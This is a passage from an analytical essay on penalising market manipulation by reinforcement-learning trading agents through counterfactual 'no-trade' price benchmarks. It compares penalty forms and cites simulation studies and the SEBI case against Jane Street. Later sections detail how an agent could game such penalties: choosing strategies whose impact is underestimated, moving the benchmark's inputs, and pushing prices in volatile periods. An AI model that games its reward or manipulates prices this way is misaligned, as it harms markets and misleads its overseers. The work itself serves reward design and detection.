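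The exchange's record shows when the accepted candidates occurred but not their heights, and it doesn't show the rejected candidates. Nobody can recover this information, but Leclère and colleagues proved what its probability distribution must be, given the record. An accepted candidate's height is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the rate at that moment. The rejected candidates lie above the rate, and the record gives no further information about their positions.

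The algorithm starts from the queue before the agent's first order and works forward without the agent's orders. It draws a random height for each recorded event and keeps the event if that height is below the no-trade rate. When the no-trade rate exceeds the observed rate, it also adds new events at a rate equal to the difference.

In their simulations, limit orders arrive at a rate of 100 − 0.275q and traders cancel at a rate of 2 + 0.125q, where q is the length of the queue. Suppose the agent's purchases have shortened the queue of sell orders to 200, when it would otherwise be 240. Limit orders then arrive at a rate of 45 in the observed market and 34 in the no-trade market, so the algorithm keeps each recorded limit order with a probability of 34/45, or about 76 per cent. The other 24 per cent represent sellers who came only because the agent had shortened the queue, and simple deletion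 leaves their orders in. The cancellation rate is 27 in the observed market and 32 in the no-trade market, so the algorithm keeps all the recorded cancellations and adds more at a rate of 5.

If the agent sent no orders, the rates are equal throughout, so the algorithm returns the recorded path and the gap is zero. Otherwise, each run draws new heights and produces a different no-trade path, so repeated runs give the developer a distribution of possible gaps for the day.

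Leclère and colleagues tested the method on two simulated traders, one sending limit orders and the other market orders, each for a minute at 10 per cent of the usual flow. The queue soon returned to its no-trade path after the trader stopped. Part of the price change remained, because others had meanwhile traded against a queue of a different length.

They also applied the method to one day's trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on an index of US shares. The data did not identify traders, so they treated ten recorded limit orders, three filled and seven cancelled, as one trader's, and repeated the cycle three times. The estimated price effect peaked at about a third of a tick, the smallest step by which the price can move. Nobody knows the real effect of those orders, so the test shows that the method can be used on real data, but not that its estimate is correct.

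"Exact" in the title means that the paths have the right distribution if the model is right. The method assumes we know the rate of each kind of event and the rule that turns orders and queues into a price. The implemented version also assumes that other traders send the same market orders whether or not the agent trades, although Tóth and colleagues found that other traders briefly copied CFM's orders.

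### Orders that move the price while they wait

Hafsi, Lillo and Szymanski (2026), in *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model*, estimated the price rule for this kind of model from data. In its simplest form, the lasting effect of buying one unit is

m₀ + m₁ × length of the queue of sell orders

and m₁ is negative. A waiting sell order therefore holds the price down even if nobody trades with it, because it weakens the effect of other people's purchases.

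They used 263 days of E-mini trading, mostly from 2025, with about 330,000 trades in the main six hours of each day. With quantities measured in units of one average order, m₀ was 0.0043 index points and m₁ was −0.0000081, with a standard error of 0.0000017. At the average queue of 20 units, the queue reduces the effect of a purchase by only about 4 per cent. On days not used for fitting, adding the queue raised the share of price variance the model explained from 42.2 to 43.7 per cent. A much larger model with 102 measures of the order book explained 59.7 per cent, so a single queue captures only a small part of the information in the order book.

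Hafsi and colleagues then simulated the market with and without a seller's limit orders, using the same randomness in both runs. Posting 100 units over 50 seconds lowered the price by 0.015 index points, or 6 per cent of a tick, and almost all the effect lasted. The effect was nearly proportional to the amount posted, up to 200 units, the most they tried. Selling the same amount with market orders moved the price 22 times as far.

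These figures depend heavily on how quickly the queue returns to its usual length. The main estimate of this rate was about 1 per second. A fit over a wider range of queue lengths gave 1.6 per second and reduced the effect of 100 units to 0.010 points. A third fit, to the same data, gave 77 per second and an effect of 0.0003 points. A developer's choice between reasonable-looking fits could therefore change the penalty on a resting order by a factor of fifty.

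For spoofing, all three are probably too low. Hafsi and colleagues note that posting and cancelling orders may allow manipulation if it costs nothing and moves the price, but they leave the analysis to later work. In their model, the rate of other traders' market orders also doesn't depend on the length of the queue, although it did in their data. A benchmark built on the E-mini model would therefore leave out the reactions from other traders that Wang and colleagues' simulated spoofer relied on.

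### Whether the real market follows the simulator's rules

Some developers train a neural network to predict the next message in the order book instead of writing rules for the traders. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five such networks on five Nasdaq stocks. They inserted a purchase or sale split into 100 small orders, which made up about a tenth of market orders during that period. They ran each case twice with the same randomness. The inserted orders traded against the book in both runs, but the network received them as input in only one. Comparing the runs separates the mechanical effect of removing offers from the effect of other traders' reactions, which caused most of the price change.

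The networks produced price impact in all 25 combinations of network and stock, although nobody had trained them to do so. But the impact grew in proportion to order size raised to a power between 0.63 and 1.21, rather than the 0.5 given by the square-root law. It also did not fade afterwards, whereas in real markets it falls to between a half and two-thirds of its peak. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the networks' short memory.

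Suppose a simulator's price impact grows with order size to the power of 1.21, and a developer scales it so that buying 50,000 shares moves the price by 0.20. Buying 5,000 shares then moves the price by 0.012, whereas the square-root law gives 0.063, so the agent's penalty for the smaller purchase is about a fifth of what it should be. Checking that the simulated orders resemble real ones would not reveal this error, because even a plain replay of recorded data would pass that check, although its orders don't respond to the agent's trades.

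Even a simulator with the right average response would not determine the gap on a particular day. In the example with the table, suppose the no-trade market had received the shared shocks with their signs reversed. If positive and negative shocks are equally likely, each path is as realistic as before and the average gap over many days is the same, but the gap on any one day is different. No data can show which pairing of shocks is correct, because nobody observes both paths. Leclère and colleagues therefore state the shared randomness as an assumption of their model.

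Other traders may also be learning programs whose behaviour depends on the agent. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, used reinforcement learning to train a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell. A market maker that had trained without any large trader present lost heavily against a program that was working through a very large order in small, regular pieces. The researchers then trained one alongside a similar program with a smaller share of the market, and told it whether the program was buying, selling or absent. It learned to profit from the price drift that the program caused. It typically held 6 units when the program was buying and none when the program was absent. (It also held 4 when the program was selling, when it would have done better to hold fewer, so it had learned only part of the lesson.)

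If the developer reruns this market without the program, the market maker still has the policy it learned while the program was present, much like the dealers who raised their afternoon prices in advance. To remove that influence, the developer would have to retrain every learning trader without the program.

### How the two paths drift apart

In the model that Leclère and colleagues simulated, the observed and no-trade queues converge again once the agent stops. With the rates given above, the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 0.4, so it halves about every 1.7 units of the model's time. Once the queues have nearly converged, the gap between the two prices hardly changes.

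This happens because a long queue in the model attracts fewer orders and more cancellations. A simulator with more elaborate traders may not behave this way. One extra trade changes a trader's holding and therefore their next order, which may change who trades with whom for the rest of the day. The same random numbers then produce different events, and the covariance between the two runs falls. If it reached zero by the close, the difference would again have a standard deviation of 2.21, as if the runs had shared no shocks, and an average absolute size of about 1.76, even if the agent had bought only a single share.

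The agent caused that difference, since the paths would have been identical without its order. But the price was as likely to fall as to rise, so the agent couldn't use the effect to push a settlement price in a chosen direction. A penalty on the absolute gap would still lower the agent's reward, and training would teach it to avoid trading altogether.

The developer can reduce the problem by measuring the gap soon after each order, but this misses effects that arrive later. The developer can also save the state of the market before the agent trades, run many pairs of simulations from there, and average the differences before taking the absolute value, so that random differences cancel and any consistent effect on the price remains. This takes more runs, at worst the same 470 pairs that were needed with unrelated shocks.

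### Whether the reruns fit inside training

Simple rule-based simulators took about 4 seconds to produce 40,000 order-book messages on an ordinary processor, according to Nigmatulin and colleagues. The record that Balch and colleagues used contained 86,615 events between 9:30 and 10:30, so simulating a similar hour would take roughly 9 seconds.

| Method | Extra time per practice hour | Extra time for 10,000 practice hours on 100 processors |
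|---|---|---|
| One shared-noise rerun | 9 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 20 reconstructions of a recorded hour | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| A separate rerun for each of 100 orders | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| 1,000 reconstructions of a recorded hour | 2.4 hours | 10 days |

The reconstructions are those of Leclère and colleagues. Computing time for these grows in proportion to the number of simulated events, and in the table each event is assumed to take as much computing time as in the simple simulators. Hafsi and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of paths for each of their curves, but a developer could use fewer in training, where errors partly average out over many practice hours. The separate reruns are for the stepwise baseline, which compares each order with doing nothing at that moment. For these reruns, the orders are assumed to be evenly spread and each rerun to continue to the end of the hour.

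By this estimate, a single rerun would fit easily into training, and a few dozen would still be practical. Neural simulators would need more computing power, since Nigmatulin and colleagues ran theirs on a high-end graphics processor. Retraining the other traders would be less practical, because every change in the agent's policy would require another complete round of training. A developer could probably do that only occasionally, and between rounds would have to use a benchmark based on traders who had adapted to an earlier version of the agent.

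## Turning the measured gap into a penalty

However the developer obtains B, the basic formula turns the measured gap P − B into a penalty by multiplying its absolute value by c. This works as intended when B is exact, as in a shared-noise rerun of a simulated market. But if B is noisy, the formula penalises the agent mostly for price changes it didn't cause, and some other forms of the penalty work better.

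### What noise does to the basic penalty

Take a stock at 100.00 with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, a little higher than in the earlier examples. It typically moves by 2.00 over a trading day of 390 minutes, so over ten minutes it typically moves by

2.00 × √(10 ÷ 390) ≈ 0.32

If the developer uses the price at the start of a ten-minute episode as the benchmark B and measures the gap at the end, the benchmark error is the stock's own movement. If that movement follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is about 0.80 times its standard deviation of 0.32. An agent that sends no orders therefore still receives a penalty, as it does under the market regression, for an average gap of 0.255.

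If the agent pushes the price up by 0.05, the average absolute gap rises only to about 0.258, because in half the episodes the stock would have fallen anyway, and in most of those the push brings the price closer to B. For a push x that is small compared with the typical movement σ, the increase is roughly 0.4 × x² ÷ σ, or 0.003 here. With c at 1,000,000, the push adds about 3,000 to the average penalty, while a manipulator with an outside position of 1,000,000 units gains 50,000.

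Raising c does little to deter small pushes. After a push of 0.05, the gap is positive in 56 per cent of episodes and negative in 44 per cent, so pushing slightly further raises the average penalty only 12 per cent as fast as it would if the gap were always positive. Even with c at ten times the outside position, the manipulator would do best by pushing the price about 0.04, ignoring trading costs. Everybody else's penalty would be ten times as large as with c equal to the outside position.

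A developer who wants to show that the distortion of 0.05 exists at all needs about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.32 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 320 episodes

Adding 0.84 to the usual threshold of 1.96 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the distortion (the test's power). If the agent pushes the price only before the close, 320 episodes take more than a year. That number also assumes signed gaps, in which ordinary rises and falls cancel out. Absolute gaps would require about 30,000 episodes. A learning algorithm that receives only the absolute penalty has the same difficulty working out which trades increase it.

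Noise can hide the profit from manipulation as well. Tsaknaki and colleagues set the highest volatility in their simulated market from Microsoft's share price. At that level, the best round trip they could calculate, with full knowledge of the market's rules, earned 0.0048 on average with a standard deviation of 0.28. They could not distinguish this from zero in 1,000 runs, and by the formula above, doing so would take about 27,000. An agent that learns from a few hundred episodes may therefore never find such a strategy, but a developer can't count on that, because training in a simulator can run far longer and an outside position can make the profit much larger.

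### Squaring the gap

One alternative is to penalise the square of the gap. Write x for the true gap and e for the benchmark error. The average squared gap is

average of (x + e)² = x² + 2x × average of e + average of e²

If the errors average zero and don't depend on what the agent does, then on average the middle term is zero and the last is a constant. Only x² varies with the agent's actions, so the slope that guides training is on average what it would be if B were exact. The slope is still noisy, and detecting a push of 0.05 from squared gaps would take more than 26,000 episodes.

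The squared penalty is also relatively small for small pushes. Suppose the developer multiplies the squared gap by 5,000,000, so that a push of 0.20 incurs a penalty of 200,000 and cancels the manipulator's gain. A push of 0.10 then earns 100,000 and incurs a penalty of 50,000, so the manipulator makes the smaller push instead. The smaller penalty does help honest traders with small orders. Under the linear impact formula used earlier, buying 5,000 shares moves the price by 0.02, which incurs a squared penalty of 2,000 or an absolute penalty of 20,000.

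In practice the error does depend on the agent's actions, most obviously because the agent can see the price. Suppose good news raises the stock price by 0.30. The agent can sell 25,000 shares, which lowers the price by 0.10. This costs the agent about 1,250 in worse prices but reduces its squared penalty from 450,000 to 200,000. Training would therefore teach the agent to hold the price near its level before the news. The absolute penalty creates the same incentive, because the sale reduces it by 100,000.

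An agent that buys because it expects the price to rise also breaks the condition, since its errors are positive when it pushes the price up. The benchmark may also move with the push. In the earlier example of two share classes, a true gap of 0.20 was measured as 0.05, so the squared penalty would be a sixteenth of what it should be.

If B comes from a price-impact formula, the error tends to grow with the agent's orders. Suppose the formula gives half the true impact on half the days and one and a half times the true impact on the rest. On average, the absolute penalty is then right, but the squared penalty is 25 per cent too high. Squaring suits noise that the agent cannot see or influence, and little of the error in a fitted impact formula is of that kind.

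### Using the sign of the outside position

A manipulator wants the price to move in one direction, and the absolute and squared penalties ignore which. A signed penalty takes direction into account. Let W be the agent's outside position, positive if it gains from a higher price and negative if it gains from a lower one. The reward becomes

trading profit + W × P − W × (P − B) = trading profit + W × B

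In effect, the developer values the outside position at the benchmark price instead of the observed price. Moving P no longer earns the agent anything on that position, and the developer does not have to choose c. If the agent can move B, it could still gain by doing so. When B is the pre-trade price, the signed penalty also makes the reward less noisy, because W × B is fixed before the episode starts.

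This form of the penalty distinguishes the three buyers of 50,000 shares compared earlier. The manipulator is penalised 200,000. The informed buyer has no outside position and receives no penalty. The dealer's hedging agent receives a credit of about 10,000, because its purchases raised what the dealer owes on its options. A developer who does not want to give credits can set negative penalties to zero. An idle agent with an outside position is then penalised for an average gap of 0.128. However, each further push on the price still adds to the penalty at no less than half the full rate, so doubling the rate is enough to deter manipulation.

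The signed penalty has no effect on an agent without an outside position. Counting the agent's own shares as part of W stops it from earning paper profits by driving up their price. But the agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained ended every round trip with no shares, so there was nothing left to revalue.

### Charging only above a threshold

A developer might instead ignore gaps below some threshold and penalise only the excess. The threshold would have to be about 0.63 for an idle agent to stay below it in 19 episodes out of 20. A manipulator that pushes the price by 0.20 would also stay below it in about nine episodes out of ten. The table compares this with the other forms of penalty, for a manipulator with an outside position of 1,000,000 units and errors that don't depend on its actions.

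| Form of penalty | Idle agent's average penalty | Added by a push of 0.05 | Added by a push of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap × 1,000,000 | 255,000 | 3,000 | 48,000 |
| Squared gap × 5,000,000 | 512,000 | 12,500 | 200,000 |
| Signed gap × 1,000,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Signed gap × 1,000,000, no credits | 128,000 | 27,000 | 124,000 |
| Absolute gap above 0.63 × 1,000,000 | 6,000 | under 1,000 | 8,000 |
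| *Manipulator's gain, for comparison* | *0* | *50,000* | *200,000* |

A more accurate benchmark would allow a lower threshold, but the agent would then move the price as far as the threshold permitted. If B were exact and the threshold were 0.05, the manipulator could push the price by 0.05 every time, keep almost all of the 50,000 and never incur a penalty.

### Charging once or at every step

The developer also has to decide how often to penalise the agent. Measuring the gap every minute gives the agent faster feedback, but it penalises a lasting price change repeatedly, as happened to the hedger whose gap was measured every half hour. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a stepwise baseline partly to avoid this and partly so that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty.

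If B is the pre-trade price, even an idle agent is penalised, and measuring the gap more often increases the penalty. If the developer measures the gap every minute for ten minutes and adds up the absolute values, the idle agent's total penalty is about 1.8 instead of 0.255. Adding up repeated measurements also distorts the timing of trades. Even with an exact B, a lasting push in the first minute is penalised ten times as much as the same push in the tenth. An agent that profits from a settlement price at the end would therefore learn to trade in the last minute, when manipulators tend to trade anyway.

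Some quantities should be penalised at every step. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), the agent can be out of the market, half invested or fully invested. At each step that the simulation flags as a market crash, its reward falls by a constant times the share it has invested. Staying half invested for ten such steps therefore reduces its reward by five times the constant. That makes sense because the agent is exposed to the crash for as long as it stays invested. But a price change that the agent caused at 10:00 happened only once, even if it lasts all day.

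Penalising the change in the gap at each step gives the agent prompt feedback without counting the same gap repeatedly. If the signed gap goes from 0 to 0.05 to 0.20, the penalties are 0.05 and then 0.15, which add up to the final gap however many steps there are. The sum should stop when the settlement price is set, or the agent could cancel earlier penalties by reversing its trades afterwards. Squaring each step's change would let the agent reduce the total penalty by splitting a large push into smaller ones, since ten pushes of 0.02 would together incur only a tenth of the penalty for one push of 0.20.

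### How heavy the penalty has to be

Even with an exact benchmark, no single value of c suits all traders. A trader with an outside position of 1,000,000 units gains 200,000 dollars by pushing the price 0.20, less about 5,000 dollars in trading costs. That push would just break even if c were 975,000 per dollar of gap. But trading costs shrink faster than the push does, so a push of 0.10 would still earn 1,250 dollars. To deter pushes of every size, c has to be 1,000,000.

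At that rate, an honest buyer of 50,000 shares pays a penalty of 200,000 dollars on a trade worth 5 million. That is 4 dollars a share, forty times what its own price impact already costs it. If the buyer expects to make 20,000 dollars, as the informed buyer did, the trade loses money when c is above 100,000. But a c of 100,000 deters only outside positions of up to 100,000 units, which is twice the size of the purchase, and the manipulator's outside position is twenty times the size of the purchase.

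The obvious remedy is to set c equal to the size of the agent's outside position, as the signed penalty does automatically, so that the penalty matches the incentive. Zhang complains that real fines often don't match it, because regulators levy them where they can find incriminating messages, and the amounts may have little to do with what the trader stood to gain.

Counting contracts is not enough to measure the incentive to move the price, because many contracts don't pay in proportion to the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses contracts that pay a fixed amount if an asset's closing price is above a threshold, called the strike, and nothing if it is below. A trader can buy such a contract and then trade the asset just before the close to push its price above the strike. The push may fail because other things also affect the closing price, and it is worth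 making only when the price is already near the strike.

Suppose a contract pays 1,000,000 dollars if the example stock closes above its strike. With ten minutes left and the stock exactly at the strike, a push of 0.05 raises the chance of payment from 50 to 56 per cent, which is worth about 62,000 dollars. If the stock is 1.00 below the strike, the same push is worth about 600 dollars. The developer should therefore set c from the contract's delta, which is the change in its value per dollar of change in the stock's price, and update c as the price moves. The position can also change quickly. Zhang notes that a deposit of about 3,500 dollars was enough to buy exposure to 70,000 dollars' worth of oil.

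### Whose outside position counts

A penalty scaled to the outside position must cover all of the firm's positions, including those missing from the agent's data. If one subsidiary's agent buys shares while another subsidiary holds options on them, a penalty based on the first subsidiary's books is zero.

An Indian case shows what that would involve. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, on days when options on it expired. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that SEBI found 18 such days between January 2023 and March 2025. According to a summary by Legal 500, a guide to law firms, on the morning of 17 January 2024 Jane Street allegedly bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the index's shares and futures while building up options positions that gained if the index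 fell, with an exposure of more than 73 billion rupees. SEBI treated the four Jane Street companies involved as a single economic group.

SEBI looked more closely partly because such positions were so large. Its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* records that an exchange had already submitted a report on the group's trading in November 2024. In December, officials noticed that certain traders appeared to be running by far the largest risks on expiry days, and SEBI formed a team to examine the matter further. The officials measured those risks in "cash equivalent" terms, which put different kinds of contract on a common scale, much as delta does.

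Jane Street denies manipulation, and its defence partly concerns the no-trade price. Its lawyer told a tribunal that the index's shares rose while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Knowing the firm's outside position exactly would show how much it stood to gain from a given price change, but not whether it caused the change. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the firm's request for more detailed trading records, and SEBI described the case as still under investigation, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

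Adding up positions is harder when the companies don't openly belong to one group. In September 2026, SEBI alleged that two related entities had taken turns trading futures to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid stocks and profit on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). A developer inside a firm can at least ask for all the firm's positions, though some firms deliberately keep trading desks from seeing one another's books. In those firms, a central risk system could calculate W and send the agent only its reward.

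### A hard limit instead of a price

A fixed penalty does not deter manipulation when the profit is large enough. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) tested fixed fines in a simple model where a trader moves step by step towards a target portfolio and can sometimes get there in fewer steps by spoofing. When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most situations. Raising its cost from 1 to 4.53 left only honest actions optimal and lengthened one route from two steps to four. Making spoofing fail half the time, or nine times in ten, did not eliminate it.

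The fine worked when the target was worth 1, but because the model discounts later rewards, a valuable enough target would make the shortcut worthwhile again. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also did not need a benchmark, because each spoofing action is labelled in their model, whereas genuine purchases that move a settlement price have no such label.

Safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to keep learning agents from causing serious harm, includes methods that change the agent's reward and methods that restrict what it can try (Byrd, 2023). A restriction might forbid a walking robot from making movements that would tip it over. For a trading agent, software could block any order that would take the measured gap past 0.10, instead of penalising the gap. If B is exact, an agent with an outside position of 2,000,000 units could then move the price no further than one with 1,000,000.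 Under a penalty with c at 1,000,000, the agent with the larger position would still earn 1,000,000 dollars for each dollar it moved the price, before trading costs.

Random errors affect a limit more than a signed penalty. The penalty is wrong in individual episodes, but its errors average out over training. A limit applies to each order separately, so a false alarm can block a hedge that the dealer needs. With the pre-trade price as B, the stock's own movements would exceed a limit of 0.10 in about three-quarters of ten-minute episodes, even if the agent did nothing. To cut these false alarms to 1 per cent, the developer would have to raise the limit to about 0.82, and a push of 0.20 would then exceed it less than 3 per cent of the time. If bad news had already lowered the price by 0.50, the agent could push it up by 1.32 before reaching the limit.

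The limit works better against errors that shrink the gap in proportion. Suppose again that only a quarter of the agent's push shows up in the measured gap. A limit of 0.10 then allows a push of 0.40, which is too much but still bounded. A signed penalty would recover only a quarter of the agent's gain from manipulation, so only trading costs would stop it from pushing further.

A developer can combine the two by limiting the average gap over many episodes and raising c during training whenever the average exceeds the limit. Random errors then cancel, if the average uses signed gaps. With absolute gaps and the pre-trade price, the idle agent's average of 0.255 would exceed a limit of 0.20, and the procedure would keep raising c until the agent learned to trade against the news.

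Limits on positions avoid benchmark error because they don't require a benchmark. Under rules that SEBI issued in September 2025, NSE, the exchange behind the Bank Nifty, limits each trader's net exposure through options on an index to 50 billion rupees during the day and 15 billion at the end of the day. Traders can exceed these limits if they hold enough securities or cash against the extra exposure. A trader at the daytime limit would still gain about 50 million rupees from a move of 0.1 per cent in the index.

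## Finding how the agent can exploit benchmark errors

A benchmark can measure ordinary trades well and still fail as part of a reward. When an investigator applies it to past trades, it overestimates some gaps between the actual and counterfactual prices and underestimates others, and over many trades these errors tend to cancel. A learning agent chooses its next trades based on the penalties it has received, so it comes to favour trades whose gap the benchmark underestimates, and the errors no longer cancel.

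### Picking the lowest of ten gaps

An agent has ten equally profitable strategies for raising a closing price, and each raises it by exactly 0.20. The benchmark has a different systematic error for each strategy, which stays the same from day to day. The ten errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. A strategy chosen at random would therefore have an average measured gap of 0.20, which is correct. But training favours the strategy with the lowest measured gap, and the lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The agent's chosen strategy has an average measured gap of

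0.20 − 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.05

Under the signed penalty, a manipulator with an outside position of 1,000,000 units gains 200,000 from the push and pays a penalty of about 46,000. After roughly 5,000 in trading costs, it keeps about 149,000. With an exact benchmark, the penalty would have cancelled the gain, and the manipulator would have lost the 5,000 in trading costs.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A company that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) also applies to gaps. The agent picks the strategy with the lowest measured gap, so that gap is no larger than the measured gap of the least-distorting strategy. On average, the least-distorting strategy's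 measured gap equals its true gap, which is no larger than the picked strategy's true gap. The picked strategy's measured gap is therefore, on average, no larger than its true gap. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

The effect grows with the number of strategies, but more and more slowly. With three strategies, the average measured gap of the chosen one is 0.115. With thirty, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an effect of around two standard deviations, which would bring the measured gap down to about zero. A neural network can represent far more than thirty strategies, but many of them are similar and share most of their error, and this positive correlation weakens the effect. If all the strategies had the same error, there would be no strategy with a more favourable error to pick.

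Real differences between the strategies also weaken the effect. If three strategies raise the price by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, an agent that picks the lowest measured gap chooses the least harmful strategy 73 per cent of the time. The benchmark still understates the chosen strategy's gap by 0.054 on average. Smith and Winkler's original figures implied only 0.022, but they contained a mistake. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that the effect fades more slowly than Smith and Winkler had thought.

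Random errors don't give the agent this opportunity. If the benchmark has a new random error in every episode, a strategy whose measured gap is low by luck in one episode still has an average gap of 0.20 in the next. After 100 tries of each strategy, the average error for each has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Picking the strategy with the lowest average then understates the gap by about 0.015, and this understatement disappears in later episodes. A recurring error keeps the measured gap at 0.05 for as long as the agent uses the strategy. The agent can also exploit errors that look random to the developer if it can predict them from the time of day or a news signal.

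The company in Smith and Winkler's example eventually learns that its project has earned less than expected, but the developer of a trading agent never observes the true gap. Testing the strategy on new days with the same benchmark gives 0.05 again.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge. If the developer believed that the true gaps for such strategies averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the right correction would move every measured gap halfway towards 0.20. The agent's measured gap of 0.05 would become about 0.12. The correction doesn't change the order of the strategies, so the agent would still prefer the same one, but the manipulator would keep only about half as much. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. For a gap penalty, the only record of true gaps comes from simulated markets.

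A developer could also calculate the gap with three benchmarks and penalise the largest result. If the benchmarks' errors were independent, the lowest of the ten penalties would reflect a gap of about 0.17 instead of 0.05. But a typical strategy's penalty would reflect 0.285 instead of 0.20, so honest traders would be penalised too heavily. Benchmarks that use the same price data also share errors, so the protection would be weaker than calculated here.

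### Which errors training is likely to find

An error does harm only if training leads the agent to it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely, in cases where the score is an imperfect estimate of what the designer wants. It proves that errors hardly matter for outputs that the model rarely produced at the start or whose estimated reward is low. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up learning, because it steers the model towards better ones.

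The most dangerous benchmark error is therefore probably one that puts too low a penalty on a profitable trade the agent already makes fairly often. Even if the error is too small to make the agent settle on that trade, it can slow the agent's progress towards better ones. A developer could start training from a policy that follows an honest hedging schedule, so that manipulative trades are rare at first. But this gives only limited protection, because many training methods randomly vary an agent's trades to help it discover profitable ones it rarely makes.

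*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes correcting the reward during training. Reward hacking means earning a high estimated reward without doing what the designer intended. The method compares behaviour under the current reward with that of a trusted reference policy, collects judgements about which is better, and adjusts the reward. The paper proves limits on the performance lost during this process, under assumptions that include a fixed statistical model of the judgements. For a trading agent, the hedging schedule could be the reference policy. A person couldn't reliably judge from two price charts which agent had distorted the price more, but a developer could find out in a simulator with shared-noise replay.

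### Trading where the estimate is too low

In the earlier example, buying 50,000 shares raised the price by 0.20 under both the linear impact formula and the square-root law, but the linear formula gave lower figures for smaller purchases. Suppose the market follows the square-root law and the benchmark uses the linear formula. The benchmark then underestimates the impact most for a purchase of 12,500 shares, which raises the price by 0.10, but the penalty counts only 0.05 of that. A manipulator with an outside position of 1,000,000 units keeps 50,000 under the signed penalty, less about 800 in trading costs. The agent can learn to exploit this error without knowing either formula, because purchases of about this size earn the highest reward.

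In trading records, this would appear as a cluster of orders of a particular size. If the formula was based on data from calm afternoons, the orders might instead cluster near the market's opening or at moments when the order book is thin. The price would also rise by more than the formula predicts after the agent's purchases. If the agent finishes buying within a minute, and the stock typically moves by 0.08 in that time, about 20 purchases would give the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the unexplained rise of 0.05.

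An informed agent would leave similar evidence, because it buys when the price is about to rise anyway. To tell an informed agent from one that exploits benchmark errors, the developer can randomise some orders of the size the agent now favours, as described earlier, then refit the formula with the results. After retraining, the agent may move to another size or time of day where the new formula's estimates are too low, so the developer has to repeat the check.

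### Moving the benchmark's inputs

The signed penalty values the agent's outside position at the benchmark B, so the agent can still gain by moving B. It can do so through trades that affect B's inputs, which bring B towards the price. The offsetting trades described earlier instead bring the price back towards B.

The pre-trade price is especially exposed to this. Suppose B is the average price during the ten minutes before the agent's session, and another of the firm's agents has just bought 50,000 shares. If the resulting rise of 0.20 lasts, it is in both B and the settlement price. The measured gap is zero, and the firm keeps the full 200,000. Both agents will learn this pattern if they train on the firm's total profit. (Generators in electricity markets have a similar opportunity when their own past offers determine their reference levels.)

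A regression on the wider market can understate the gap even if the agent trades only one stock. If that stock makes up 5 per cent of the index and the agent pushes its price up by 0.20 per cent, the index rises by 0.01 per cent. With b at 1.2, as in the earlier example, B rises by 0.012, so the measured gap is 6 per cent too small. The agent could shrink the gap further by also buying other shares in the index, although moving a whole index is usually expensive. A second class of the same company's shares might be much cheaper to move.

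A developer can check for this in a simulator by computing B from both runs of a shared-noise replay. If B is supposed to estimate the no-trade price, it should be the same whether or not the agent sends its orders, and any difference is contamination. On a real exchange, the developer can check whether B tends to rise after randomly timed purchases. The developer can also look for trades that lose money in the instruments or periods used to calculate B, since the agent may be making up those losses through a smaller penalty.

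The simplest defence is to exclude every instrument the firm trades from the benchmark and to take the pre-trade price before any of the firm's agents starts trading. The developer could also use the median of several related instruments, so that moving the price of one has little effect, or choose the pre-trade window at random after the session. All of these measures make the benchmark less accurate.

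### Waiting for volatile markets

Some penalties apply only to gaps above a threshold, which often depends on the benchmark's standard error. In the ten-minute example, the threshold was 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.63. If volatility triples, the threshold rises to about 1.88.

This gives the agent more than a wider allowance. Under the square-root law, price impact is proportional to volatility, so if volatility triples and trading volume is unchanged, an order that would otherwise move the price by 0.20 moves it by 0.60. The agent's gain from manipulation rises from 200,000 to 600,000, but the measured gap still exceeds the threshold in only about one episode in ten. Its penalties and trading costs also triple, so manipulation becomes three times as profitable. Training would teach the agent to push the price most when volatility is high.

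The developer can look for this by checking whether the gaps tend to favour the agent's outside position. Heavier trading in volatile periods isn't enough evidence, because a dealer hedging options also has to trade more then. In the example, each push of 0.60 is smaller than the stock's typical movement of 0.96, but about 20 volatile episodes would give the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the pattern. A signed penalty without a threshold adds up such gaps automatically. If the developer has to keep a threshold, limiting the agent's outside position more tightly in volatile periods would reduce what the agent can gain.

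The agent may also be able to raise the threshold itself. If the developer estimates volatility from recent prices, pushing a price up and letting it fall back will increase the estimate. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) studies a similar weakness in funds that have to sell when measured volatility rises. It finds that the incentive to manipulate such funds is strongest in calm markets, partly because measured volatility is easiest to change then.

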